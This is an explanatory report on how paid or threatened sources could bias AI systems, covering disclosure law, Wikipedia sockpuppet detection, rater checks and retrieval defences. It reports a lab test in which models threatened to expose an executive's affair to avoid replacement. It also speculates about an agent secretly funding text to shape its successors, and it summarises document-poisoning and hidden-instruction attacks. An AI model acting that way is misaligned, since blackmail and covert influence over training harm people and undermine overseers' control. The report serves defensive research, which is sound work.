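An agent with aims of its own would need money that nobody was monitoring, which may be difficult to earn. *KIs sollen autonom Geld verdienen* (Gramsch, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents told to make money on their own mostly caused problems.

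In one RentAHuman task, an account named "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote, "I need a body." The request sounded self-interested, but language models readily write in character, and a person may have asked one to write this. A robot shell also would not give an agent influence over a source.

Laboratory tests offer stronger evidence about pressure. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement, so the test shows that models can make such threats under these conditions, but not how often they would do so at work.

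An agent might pay people to shape its successors' training data so that later models share its preferences, but this is pure conjecture. The agent would have to care what those models were like, hide its spending for months and pick pages that a developer would crawl and keep. It would also need a great deal of text. A spammer would need roughly 260,000 comments to repeat Graf and colleagues' brand experiment, which would cost about $260,000 at $1 a comment, the lowest price on RentAHuman. The agent could write them itself for far less.

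## How captured sources are detected

An investigator can tell that a company or an AI agent has paid or threatened a source only from the traces this leaves. Payments appear in financial records, groups of accounts show patterns of activity, copied articles contain matching sentences, and dishonest ratings disagree with other ratings. Neither a bank transfer nor a changed sentence is enough on its own to show that someone paid for the change.

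### Financial records and disclosure registers

Montesinos's receipts became public because his government collapsed, while the payments to Clock Tower X became public under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires foreign agents to disclose the money they receive and spend, and the terms of the deal even if nobody wrote them down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)*. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it applies to anyone who acts at the request or under the control of a foreign government, company or individual, and who tries to influence the American public on policy or does public relations work for them in the United States. Agents must register within ten days of agreeing to the work and before starting it, report again every six months, and label the material they distribute. Officials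 can inspect their accounts, and a wilful violation carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

The register misses most of the deals that would matter to the air purifier company. It leaves out threats and purely American deals, and a foreign manufacturer could probably rely on an exemption for private, nonpolitical business. When an agent does register, the Department of Justice does not vouch for the filing, and a description such as "Digital Advertising" reveals little about what the money bought.

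ICNL (2026), a legal group that advises nonprofits and wants the law narrowed, explains that foreign money alone does not trigger the duty to register. In March 2024 the department decided that an American nonprofit with a grant from a foreign one did not have to register, partly because the foreign group did not significantly influence its work. Like the definition of capture, the decision depended partly on control, which is much harder for outsiders to see than a grant.

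Enforcement also varies with the government's priorities. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal cases to conduct resembling espionage and disbanded the Justice Department's task force on foreign influence. In September 2026 the department asked the public to report unregistered foreign agents.

Wikipedia's own disclosure rule has a similar gap. Under the Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure*, professors must disclose if their university pays them for edits about the university, but not if they earn an ordinary salary and the university only encourages them to contribute. An employee can therefore make undisclosed edits to please an employer without breaking the rule.

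People who ignore disclosure rules sometimes give themselves away. Smallbones (2020), in *The Signpost*, a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, investigated Percepto, an Israeli reputation management firm that had used twelve secret accounts. The firm would probably have escaped notice if it had not made two small editing mistakes.

### Patterns left by accounts

Wikipedia is unusually easy to investigate because it publishes every change to an article, the account that made it and how many people read the page, as the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* explains. Researchers have used these records to train programs that look for paid editors.

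*Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia* (2020), by Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues, was an early attempt at automatic detection. According to Bayer (2020), in *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020*, they used 1,006 accounts that 23 past investigations had tied to undisclosed paid editing, and 98 more they had identified by hand. For comparison, they took new articles from March 2019 by editors with fewer than 200 edits who did not seem to be working for pay. They trained a program on simple features, such as the number of categories on an article and the time between an editor's changes. One of the most useful features was the share of an editor's changes that were under 10 bytes. Wikipedia gives accounts more rights after a few edits, so paid editors typically made about ten trivial edits before creating a promotional article.

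The program scored a paid article higher than an honest one about 98% of the time, and a paid editor higher than an honest one 94% of the time. But the volunteer who had compiled the data commented under Bayer's report that when he last tried the method on new articles, it labelled half of them as paid. He had not checked the published version, but he recalled that the earlier one had scored about as well in testing. The program may have learned the habits of the agencies in those 23 investigations instead of the general signs of paid editing. Another commenter expected professional editors to change their habits easily once they knew what the program detected.

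Later work has concentrated on *sockpuppets*, several accounts run by one person, often to fake agreement. The program in Sakib and Spezzano's *Automated Detection of Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia* scored 0.82 on a measure that combines the share of sockpuppets found with the share of flagged accounts that were sockpuppets. The data included 17,000 confirmed sockpuppets. Raszewski and De Kock's *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) set a harder and more realistic test. Its program was trained on about 12,000 past investigations, then had to adapt to each new one. It used edits from the busiest account in a group to identify edits from the group's other accounts, based only on the article's title and the short note that editors attach to a change. About 69% of the edits it flagged came from those other accounts, and it found 71% of the edits they made.

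Nearly a quarter of the edits had no note, so the program had very little to analyze. Raszewski and De Kock also expect people to use AI to disguise their style. They conclude that their program can't replace human investigators, but could flag accounts for them to examine.

On Wikipedia, an editor who suspects that two accounts belong to one person presents evidence, such as the same unusual changes to the same articles, and an administrator decides the case. If the behaviour is suggestive but not conclusive, the editor can ask for help from a CheckUser, a trusted volunteer who can see technical records such as IP addresses. Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases* says that CheckUsers will not publicly connect an account to an IP address. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation built a tool that brings suspicious accounts to CheckUsers' attention, according to *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers*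 (2025), a page on Wikimedia's software tracker, Phabricator.

Technical records help only for a short time. *Wikipedia sockpuppetry* (University of Sydney, 2015), a commentary on a case involving the British politician Grant Shapps, says that these records usually went back only a couple of months at the time. A Wikipedia administrator had blocked an account called Contribsx partly because it resembled two accounts that had been inactive for five years, and admitted relying mainly on similarities in behaviour.

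Even a successful investigation usually shows only that one person runs several accounts, not who is paying for the edits. A careful editor who takes money but uses a single account leaves no linked accounts to find.

### Copied phrasing

Investigators can connect sources that share no accounts by comparing their text. Waight and colleagues traced Chinese government scripts to unrelated websites by matching sequences of words. Matching works well when a sponsor sends everyone the same text, but honest outlets also copy from news agencies and press releases. A match shows that two texts have a common origin, but an investigator still has to find out why the second publisher used the material.

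A sponsor can avoid exact matches between copies by having an AI system reword each one. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), by ISD, a think tank that researches disinformation, grouped edits by meaning instead of exact wording. One group contained nine editors and four sockpuppets. The sockpuppets had all updated figures, including the sizes of the two armies, on a page about relations between Russia and Ukraine. An honest volunteer might well update the same figures, so ISD proposes using similarity only to pick accounts for closer examination.

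### Checks on raters

A dishonest rating is a single click, so a developer has to look for patterns across many ratings. One common check is to mix in questions whose right answers the developer already knows. Another is to compare each rater's choices with those other raters made on the same answers.

Both checks catch careless raters more easily than bribed ones. In the earlier InstructGPT example, secretly reversing every twentieth rating lowered a rater's agreement with colleagues only from 73% to about 71%. If 40 raters share 30,000 comparisons, each makes 750. With that many, an honest rater's measured agreement would typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points through chance alone:

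√(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 750) ≈ 0.016

About three of the 40 honest raters would therefore look at least as bad as the dishonest one. Test questions with known answers also wouldn't expose a rater who lies only about one air purifier, unless one of the questions was about that purifier.

A developer can learn more by checking each subject separately. Suppose honest raters prefer the answer with the ozone warning 70% of the time, and one rater rejects it six times out of six. The probability of an honest rater doing that is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. But a developer who didn't know which subject to suspect would have to check them all. If the 30,000 comparisons covered 1,500 subjects, and one rater judged six comparisons on each subject, about one honest rater would look equally suspicious by chance. The developer could easily investigate both that rater and the captured one. But if the manufacturer paid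 six raters to reverse one rating each, this check would find nothing.

Comparing raters with each other also fails when one buyer has paid most of them, because the honest raters are then the ones who disagree with the majority. Someone has to work out the right answer independently, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

### Why most flagged documents are innocent

Captured documents are probably rare, and this makes even an accurate detector unreliable. Suppose a corpus has one million documents, of which 1,000 come from captured sources. A detector finds 90% of the captured documents and wrongly flags only 1% of the others:

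| | Captured | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged documents, or about 8%, are captured. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one honest document in 1,000.

The Wikipedia detectors have the same problem. Roughly a third of the edits in Raszewski and De Kock's data came from sockpuppets, and their average results imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 16% of the honest edits. About 69% of its flags were right, but that would fall to about 4% if only one edit in 100 came from a sockpuppet.

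A developer who automatically deleted everything the detector flagged would remove most of the captured documents and lose 1% of the honest ones. Developers already discard far more text than that for being repetitive or badly written, but the honest documents lost here would mainly be those that resemble captured ones, such as detailed, favourable reviews of little-known products. If one of those reviews contained the only published ozone measurement, deleting it would hide the information the manufacturer wanted hidden. Automatic deletion is therefore safest on subjects that many other documents cover.

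People could review the flagged documents instead. At ten minutes each, this would take 1,815 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognised 80% of the captured documents and mistakenly rejected 5% of the honest ones, they would reject 720 captured documents and about 500 honest ones, so about two in five rejected documents would be honest.

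A second kind of evidence helps more. Suppose a second detector, based on payments instead of text, is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. Among the documents the first detector flagged, it would flag 810 of the 900 captured ones and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so 89% of the documents flagged by both would be captured. In practice, the two detectors would probably share some mistakes. For example, both could flag an independent reviewer who carries advertising and writes warmly about a good product.

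These calculations also assume that nobody writes text to get past the detector. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training data can pass screening.

### Selective truth and missing facts

Programs can detect loaded language more easily than a misleading choice of facts. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly from the Wikimedia Foundation note that most quantitative studies of Wikipedia's neutrality measure only tone. A program can judge tone from the page alone, but it needs to know what other reliable sources contain to judge whether the page gives each view its proper weight. Johnson and colleagues cite research on American politics that traced slant across the whole subject largely to gaps in coverage rather than to the content of existing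 articles.

Some language models struggle to detect bias even when it shows in the wording. A paper that Bri (2026) reviews in *The Signpost* found that language models recognised biased Wikipedia edits with 64% accuracy, when guessing would have given 50%. Newer models may do better than the old ones tested, but a true sentence can mislead without biased wording.

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) gives an example from a copy of Russian Wikipedia that other people now edit separately. The original article on Vladimir Samokish said he was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The copy still says he is on the sanctions lists but leaves out the invasion. The change is obvious beside the original, but everything left in the sentence is true, so someone who reads only the copy has no reason to suspect it.

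Investigators may also have to look beyond the page to find out who made a change. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) describes tests for AI agents that act as Wikipedia investigators. In one, an account connected to a drug company has reworded an antitrust fine as a "negotiated agreement". The wording could be innocent, and the best clue is the editor's connection to the company. In another, an automatic system has flagged an accurate, well-sourced edit about a cartel, which the agent should leave alone. An agent that reverted every suspicious edit would pass only the first test.

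If a source left a fact out from the start, investigators have no earlier version to compare. They can still look for a pattern across many cases, as Beattie and colleagues did with newspapers' coverage of car recalls. Suppose the purifier reviewer normally publishes an ozone figure in 80% of her reviews. One omission would mean little, because she leaves the figure out of one review in five anyway. If she left it out for all four purifiers from one sponsor, the probability of her doing so by chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. In the invented case, however, the company paid her to omit one figure about one machine, so no statistical test of her published reviews could show that the omission was deliberate.

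### Sincere authors and sources captured late

A sponsor may pay a writer who already agrees with it, so a payment and slanted writing don't prove capture. A captured writer can also claim to have held the sponsor's view all along.

The Signpost (2022) describes a study that found Wikipedia editors inserting pro-Russian bias but could not establish whether the Kremlin had commissioned any of it. Some of the editors could have been Russians who believed what they wrote. Johnson and colleagues warn researchers not to treat an editor's point of view as a violation of Wikipedia's neutrality rules, because articles can become more balanced when editors with opposing views work on them.

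If a writer held the same views before the payments and only their audience has grown since, the sponsor may have paid to spread those views rather than to change them. The payments still affect an AI system if they increase the amount of text on one side, but it would be wrong to call the writer corrupt. The writer's earlier work also can't show whether they would now change their mind if the payments stopped.

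A source captured after years of honest work still looks trustworthy because of its past articles, both to readers and to a program that scores sources by their history. Comparing its new articles with its old ones can reveal the change, as it did with the Hungarian newspaper *Magyar Nemzet*, though a new editor or better evidence can also change what a source says. A capture is hardest to detect just after it happens, when the source has published only one or two dishonest articles among hundreds of honest ones.

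If investigators find a change, they can limit their judgment to the affected work. Johnson and colleagues report that Wikipedia's editors consider the technology site CNET generally reliable only for articles published before October 2020, and HuffPost reliable only on subjects other than politics. A similar note on the purifier reviewer could apply only to her tests of one sponsor's products.

### False accusations

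A wrong accusation can make an honest reviewer lose her readers and an honest volunteer lose an account built up over years. Raszewski and De Kock point out that some people have good reasons to keep a second account, such as safety when they edit politically sensitive articles. Their program was not designed to distinguish these people from cheats. Exposing a dissident's second account could do far more harm than a mistaken block.

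Honest people can also look guiltier than dishonest ones. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied hoax articles on Wikipedia and found that genuine articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes by editors looked even less like typical Wikipedia articles than real hoaxes did. Editors seem to have relied heavily on surface features, such as links and information boxes. Honest newcomers often lack a professional paid editor's knowledge of how a good article should look.

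An accused person may be unable to clear their name. Wikipedia's CheckUsers refuse editors' requests for a technical check to "prove your innocence". This is reasonable, because a check that finds no connection would not rule out a second device or a cash payment. Similarly, the purifier reviewer could publish all her bank statements without convincing someone who believed the company had paid her another way.

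Powerful people can therefore use an accusation of capture to discredit an honest source. The purifier company could claim that a rival had paid the reviewer to invent the ozone problem. It could also fake the evidence, as the gamblers did when they forged a reply from Emanuel Fabian, or hire accounts to praise the reviewer so clumsily that they seemed to be working for her. Smallbones warns that someone may impersonate a firm on Wikipedia to embarrass it.

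Governments can do the same through the law. During the McCarthy era, the US Justice Department prosecuted the civil rights activist W.E.B. Du Bois under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which is meant to expose hidden influence. ICNL warns that the act is vague enough for a government to use it against voices it dislikes. ICNL also notes that a presidential memorandum of September 2025 told counterterrorism investigators to investigate nonprofits with close foreign ties for possible violations. Some of those groups may be working for foreign governments, but an investigation can put pressure on a group by frightening away donors and staff before anyone establishes the facts.

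Weaker evidence should therefore lead to milder action. An unusual pattern justifies asking a source about its funding or looking for a second report, but not publicly listing it as captured. When the disputed claim can be tested, investigators may not need to accuse anyone. If another laboratory measures the purifier's ozone, readers will know whether the machine is safe without having to establish whether the company paid the reviewer.

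## What makes AI systems harder to mislead through captured sources

Investigators often can't tell which source a company has paid, so it would help if AI systems could answer well even when a few of their sources are captured. Developers can limit how much one document sways an answer, or get models to account for a speaker's interests. Governments and funders can make sources harder to buy or frighten.

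### Answering from each document separately

A chatbot normally reads all its retrieved pages together, so one misleading page can affect how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each page alone and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. For other questions, one version collects the keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, and the model writes its reply from those keywords without seeing the pages again.

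Suppose a chatbot retrieves ten pages about the air purifier and asks of each one whether the machine gives off too much ozone. Seven pages lead to "yes" and three to "no", a margin of four votes. If the manufacturer captures one of the seven, "yes" loses a vote and "no" gains one, so the margin shrinks by two and the result is six to four. A second captured page makes it five to five, and a third reverses the answer. In general, a majority with a margin of m votes survives k captured pages if

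2 × k < m

Each captured page has only one vote, so its wording makes no difference. The defence can therefore offer a guarantee that holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten pages per question, one of them controlled by the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, a small model answered 81% correctly, and for 71% of questions the answer was guaranteed to be correct whatever the attacker put on one page. When the model had to write a short answer, the guarantee covered only 38% of questions. The defence did better in practice. A planted false page led an undefended model to give the attacker's answer 80% of the time, compared with 15% for a model using the keyword version of the defence. The defence made answers take 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The guarantee disappeared when the attacker controlled five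 of the ten pages.

Later methods are designed to keep more information than a list of keywords does. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document alone, but then uses a second program to find answers that contradict each other. The model then reads the full text of the largest group of documents whose answers don't conflict. If two groups are equally large, it reads the one with higher-ranked search results. This works much better for long answers. When one of ten documents contained hidden instructions to the model, biographies written by GPT-4o-mini scored 78 or 79 out of 100, compared with about 61 for RobustRAG.

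*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate small model, and discards documents whose effect differs from that of the majority. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares groups of documents, on the condition that most groups contain no false documents. Eight documents form 56 possible groups of three. If one document is false, 35 groups exclude it, which is a majority. If two are false, only 20 groups exclude both, so at these settings the condition holds for at most one false document in eight.

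| Method | Documents an attacker may control under the guarantee | Result in tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Depends on the question; no guarantee at 5 of 10 | Attacker's answer given at most 15% of the time | Up to 3.65 times as slow |
| Shen and colleagues | Up to a fifth | GPT-4o-mini 70% to 76% accurate on news under attack, 76% without one | A separate answer for every document |
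| Quan and colleagues | Fewer than half | Attacker's answer given 3% to 11% of the time | Up to 15 points of accuracy when there is no attack |
| Tan and colleagues | 1 of 8 | Attacker's answer given 0% to 9% of the time | Up to 14 points of accuracy when there is no attack |

The guarantees also depend on technical conditions, such as how often the program that checks for contradictions is wrong. Most of the tests used small models, and the attackers wanted a particular wrong answer. Real attackers may also control more documents. When Quan and colleagues planted four or more false documents among ten, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

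#### Votes about a missing fact

These methods have more trouble with a captured source that leaves something out. Suppose nine reviews of the purifier don't mention ozone and one honest review reports it. RobustRAG works well if the user asks specifically about ozone. The model answers "I don't know" based on each of the nine reviews that omit it, RobustRAG ignores those answers, and the result is based on the honest review.

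If the user only asks whether the purifier is any good, all ten reviews produce an answer. Under Xiang and colleagues' settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of the ten. That rule would keep "quiet" and drop "ozone", so the defence itself would remove the warning. Quan and colleagues' method keeps at most five of the ten documents, those nearest the consensus, and might well discard the honest review too. Shen and colleagues' method has a better chance of keeping it, because "quiet and effective" doesn't contradict "gives off ozone". But if the separate answers were "safe" and "unsafe", the honest review would be outvoted nine to one.

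A developer could reduce this problem by having the system break a general question about a product into specific ones about fire, noise, ozone and other known hazards. For each hazard, the system would then count only the sources that had tested for it. This would make answers slower and wouldn't help with a hazard missing from the list.

### Votes between models trained on different text

The same idea can protect training. In deep partition aggregation, a technique designed for image classifiers, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A corrupted document can affect only the model that learned from it, so corrupting one part changes at most one vote and cannot reverse a seven-to-three result.

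How many models a source can influence depends on how the developer divides the text. If the purifier reviewer has 40 pages and the developer assigns pages at random to ten parts, each part has only a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of containing none of them, so she could influence nearly every model. Putting all the pages from her site into one part would limit her to one model's vote.

The method has serious drawbacks for large language models. Each of the ten models would learn from only a tenth of the text and would probably be much less knowledgeable and capable than a single model trained on all of it. Giving every model as much text as before would take ten times as much computation and ten times as much text, which developers may not be able to find. Answering each question would also require running ten models instead of one. And a fact that appears on only one website would reach only one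 model, so the other nine could outvote it unless they abstained.

A version that takes less computation would train one shared model on most of the text and use separate copies only for the final stage, such as learning from raters' choices. Ten copies, each trained on different raters' choices, could vote on whether an answer about the purifier needs an ozone warning. This would limit a bribed rater's influence, but it would not correct errors that the shared model had already learned from misleading text.

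### Counting owners instead of documents

All these guarantees hold only up to a certain number of bad documents, and one buyer can control many. Suppose the chatbot finds ten reviews of the purifier. Seven call it safe, including six funded by the manufacturer, and three report too much ozone. If each review gets one vote, "safe" wins seven to three. If the six funded reviews share one vote, "too much ozone" wins three to two.

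The guarantee failed because it assumed that the attacker controlled few of the documents, and here the attacker controlled most of them. Retrieving more documents would not help if the manufacturer funded those too.

Developers can start by checking where each document got its facts. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) contains instructions for an AI judge that groups sources by "evidence root". Reposts of an article, copies of a press release and several analyses of the same data share a root and count once, but two reporters who each interview witnesses to the same event count separately. An answer passes if its sources have at least two roots, so an answer that cited only a hundred websites repeating one laboratory's ozone figure would fail.

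The rule would still count two laboratories as independent if the manufacturer paid both to run separate tests. A developer would also have to check funding and ownership, using company registers, lobbying disclosures and sponsorship notices. Even these records can make sources look independent when they aren't, as they would have in Hungary, where state advertising supported several owners with no close business ties.

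If the system treated every financial connection as control, the manufacturer could buy a small advertisement on each of the three sites that report ozone. The system would then merge all the sites that took the manufacturer's money, counting the three honest reviews and the six paid ones as a single vote. It would be safer to look at how much of a site's income comes from one company, though small websites seldom publish their accounts.

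Sources can also be partly dependent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three AI agents which use the same underlying model or the same collection of documents may provide much less information than three separate messages suggest. Statisticians have a simple formula for the effective number of independent sources among n sources whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other:

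n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten reviews provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide only about as much as two. A developer could estimate the correlation from the reviewers' past mistakes, but reviewers who took money to hide one ozone figure might have disagreed freely about everything else, which would make them look independent.

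### Whether models discount interested speakers

A reader who knows that a manufacturer paid for a review can still read it but trust it less. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how wary AI agents are of persuasion, cites a finding that people also consider research less credible once they learn it was privately funded.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models make similar allowances. They compared the models with people and with a mathematical account of how a sensible listener would reason. In that account, a speaker weighs the listener's benefit, R_L, against their own, R_S:

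value of a recommendation to the speaker = λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

λ measures how much the speaker cares about the listener, from 0 (completely selfish) to 1 (completely selfless). Suppose a bad purifier would cost a reader $100 and the reviewer earns $300 for recommending it. If λ is 0.5, the recommendation is worth −$50 + $150 = $100 to the reviewer, who therefore makes it. If λ is 0.8, it is worth −$80 + $60 = −$20, so the reviewer doesn't. A reader who thinks λ is about 0.5 should learn very little from the recommendation, because the reviewer would recommend the purifier whether it was good or bad.

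In one experiment, speakers recommended financial, medical and property choices. They differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they would earn from the recommendation. Models that answer without reasoning at length discounted the speakers much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, matched people less consistently, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.87.

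The researchers then gave models the text of 300 randomly chosen sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos and asked about the quality of the products. The correlation between the models' judgments and the sensible listener's fell below 0.2. The models seemed to overlook who was speaking and what the speaker stood to gain amid the other details. Reminding them to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives improved their judgments substantially.

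Telling a model to think harder may not have the same effect. In another experiment, two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture, and one player could see the other's advice. People moved about a third of the way towards the advice. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually moved more than 60% of the way when they had to reason step by step. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more cautious.

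All the YouTube advertisements were openly sponsored, so they are an easier test than a secret deal would be. When the reviewer leaves out the ozone figure, nothing in the review reveals an incentive, so even perfect reasoning about motives would not help a model.

#### Warnings about a source

Developers could have a separate program look for financial interests before the model reads a page. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose scoring each page for the question at hand, since a manufacturer's site may be biased about its own purifier and reliable about the weather. Reviewers rate four things from 0 to 1: the source's material interest (I), how strongly it argues for one side (A), how poorly it discloses the interest (O) and how independent it appears (P). The score is

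(I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

A reviewer who has a secret contract and writes in a restrained style might deserve ratings of 1, 0.25, 1 and 1, which give a score of about 0.71. But someone who didn't know about the contract would rate her interest as 0, and any 0 rating makes the score 0. The score is therefore most useful for interests that an investigator can find, such as affiliate links that pay a site for each sale.

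In a pilot study, 72 of 186 rated pages scored 0.5 or more, including over half of the pages that recommended products. Removing those 72 pages would have left about 62% of the evidence, with higher-ranked pages counted more heavily. Only one person rated each page, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the answers improved. They suggest that a chatbot could often keep a page and mention the source's interest beside the claim. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) warns that a disclosure elsewhere on the page isn't enough to show that the chatbot's answer kept the relevant context.

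There is better evidence that models pay attention to explicit warnings. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, gave 19 models 60 invented cases in which a research agent had found a misleading document, such as an appeal from a fake charity. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user. Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. Averaged across the 19 models, these were the results:

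| Information given to the model | Misleading documents passed on |
|---|---|
| None | 87.7% |
| Refutation | 39.0% |
| Warning about the source | 15.0% |
| Both | 4.7% |

Larger models were not consistently more careful than smaller ones. The test contained only misleading documents, so a model that rejected every document with a warning would have got a perfect score. The test also didn't measure how many honest sources the models would reject after a false accusation. Schlichtkrull wrote the warnings himself, so they were correct, but a real system would have to produce its own. He notes that the best automatic fact-checking systems at the time judged only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly.

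Simple labels have a similar weakness. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that ranks health documents partly by type of source. All ten false documents were labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated". A captured medical journal would carry a trusted label, so the system would presumably rank its articles higher.

#### Labels during training

A developer could also put a label such as "paid for by the manufacturer" at the top of each sponsored document before training. The model might then learn that claims under this label are less reliable. Slocum and colleagues found that a document's apparent credibility made little difference, which is some reason to doubt this would work, but they did not test training on trustworthy and untrustworthy sources that contradict each other.

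Clarke and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because their model learned to connect a habit with one user's name once it had seen enough contrasting examples from other people. A model might connect unreliability with a sponsorship label in the same way, though learning a pattern in behaviour is different from judging whether a claim is true. Researchers could test this by training a model on reviews of invented products, where reviews labelled as sponsored were wrong half the time and unlabelled ones were nearly always right. They could then add labelled and unlabelled claims about new products and see which the model treated as true. Even if the model learned to discount labelled claims, the developer would still need to know who had been paid.

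### Protecting the people

Steady funding makes it easier for a source to refuse money, and legal help makes it easier to resist a threat. The earlier example of five outlets gives an idea of how much legal help could matter. With a threatened lawsuit that would cost each outlet $1.5 million to defend, the politician could silence all five for $3.75 million. Suppose a defence fund promises to pay 80% of the legal costs. Each outlet now risks only $300,000 by refusing, so the politician must offer $1.7 million for a $2 million story:

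5 × 1.5 × $1.7 million = $12.75 million

The fund pays only if somebody sues. If its promise convinces the politician that the outlets won't give in, it may protect them at very little cost. It can't compensate a reviewer for years of worry, though, or protect anyone from violence.

The European Union has passed laws on both problems. Its 2024 directive against abusive lawsuits protects people who are sued for speaking about public matters, in cases with a cross-border element. Courts can dismiss clearly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay the costs. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires public bodies to distribute their advertising by open and fair criteria and to publish what they spend. This includes state-owned companies like those that favoured friendly newspapers in Hungary. News outlets must publish who owns them and how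 much state advertising they receive, which would also help developers identify independent sources. The act also limits when governments can force journalists to reveal their sources or put spyware on their devices.

These rules would do little about the purifier company, because its advertising money is private. They are also too new for their long-term effects to be clear. Researchers could measure the effect on state advertising by using Szeidl and Szucs's method of comparing where state-owned and private companies advertise, and applying it to the periods before and after August 2025. If the act works, the two patterns should move closer together.

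Among protections of this kind, Gujarat's audit reforms had the strongest measured effect, reducing false reports. The evidence for journalists and reviewers is less direct, since *Magyar Nemzet*'s owner changed sides at the same time as the paper lost its state advertising. Pulejo and Querubín found that better-paid politicians faced more violence, which suggests that money alone may just lead attackers to change their methods, so funding should probably come with legal and physical protection.

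Funding can also create a new dependence. If one foundation supported all ten purifier reviewers, it could influence all ten. AI companies are possible funders too, since they need good sources. Reddit has licensing deals with OpenAI and Google worth $60 million to $70 million each, according to Klonick and DiResta. But a reviewer who depended on such a deal might hesitate to criticise the company's chatbot. Having several funders on long contracts would make it harder for any one of them to apply pressure.

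Anonymity is an inexpensive way to protect people, and the sealed agreement in the ANI lawsuit kept Wikipedia's editors anonymous for a time. But it also makes independence harder to check, because ten anonymous reviewers might be one person or share a sponsor. A trusted organisation could verify the reviewers' identities and income privately, then publish only whether they were separate people with separate funding. It would need excellent security, since a leak would expose all the reviewers at once.

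### The case against relying on established outlets

For simplicity, a developer might let its chatbot use only a short list of well-known outlets. These outlets have editors, lawyers and reputations to protect, and the list would keep out most spam and fabricated institutes. Critics can object that attackers would then know exactly whom to pay or threaten, and that the list would exclude honest small sources.

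The first part of the objection has some mathematical support. If a chatbot always follows the majority of the same five outlets, an attacker who captures three of them controls every answer. If it instead picks five at random from a list of 50 for each question, three captured outlets form a majority only about once in 2,000 questions. As in Besley and Prat's model, more independent outlets make control more expensive.

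A longer list has a drawback when its extra sources are less accurate. The majority of five independent outlets is right about 99% of the time if each outlet is right 90% of the time, but only about 84% of the time if each is right 70% of the time. A developer with little reason to fear capture might therefore prefer the short list.

Shen and colleagues tested a system that repeatedly draws pairs of documents from 50 search results, choosing higher-ranked ones more often. At their settings, the top result appears in only about 19% of the pairs, so even a captured reviewer whose document ranks first has limited influence. When the top document contained hidden instructions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on news questions fell from 77% to 69%. Attacking the 25th or the last document instead did not lower accuracy.

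Concentration also gives developers more power over sources. Klonick and DiResta report that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10% to about 2% in September 2025, and that Reddit lost more than 10% of its stock market value as investors tried to understand why. Nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to punish Reddit. But an outlet that needs to be among the few sources a chatbot cites has a reason to avoid offending the chatbot's developer.

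The harm to small sources is harder to measure. Schlichtkrull warns that automatic judgments of credibility could systematically exclude marginalised people, and cites research in which journalists treated claims from men as more credible than claims from women. A small source may also be the only one that reports a fact. If the well-known reviewer has agreed to leave out the ozone figure, the warning may appear only in a forum post by someone who owns an ozone meter, and a system limited to a list of established outlets would exclude that post.

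Trusting that post over nine professional reviews would be just as unwise, since a rival manufacturer could have written it. The chatbot could instead tell the user that one forum member measured high ozone, that the professional reviews include no ozone figure, and that nobody seems to have repeated the test. A user with asthma could then choose another machine or wait for a second measurement.
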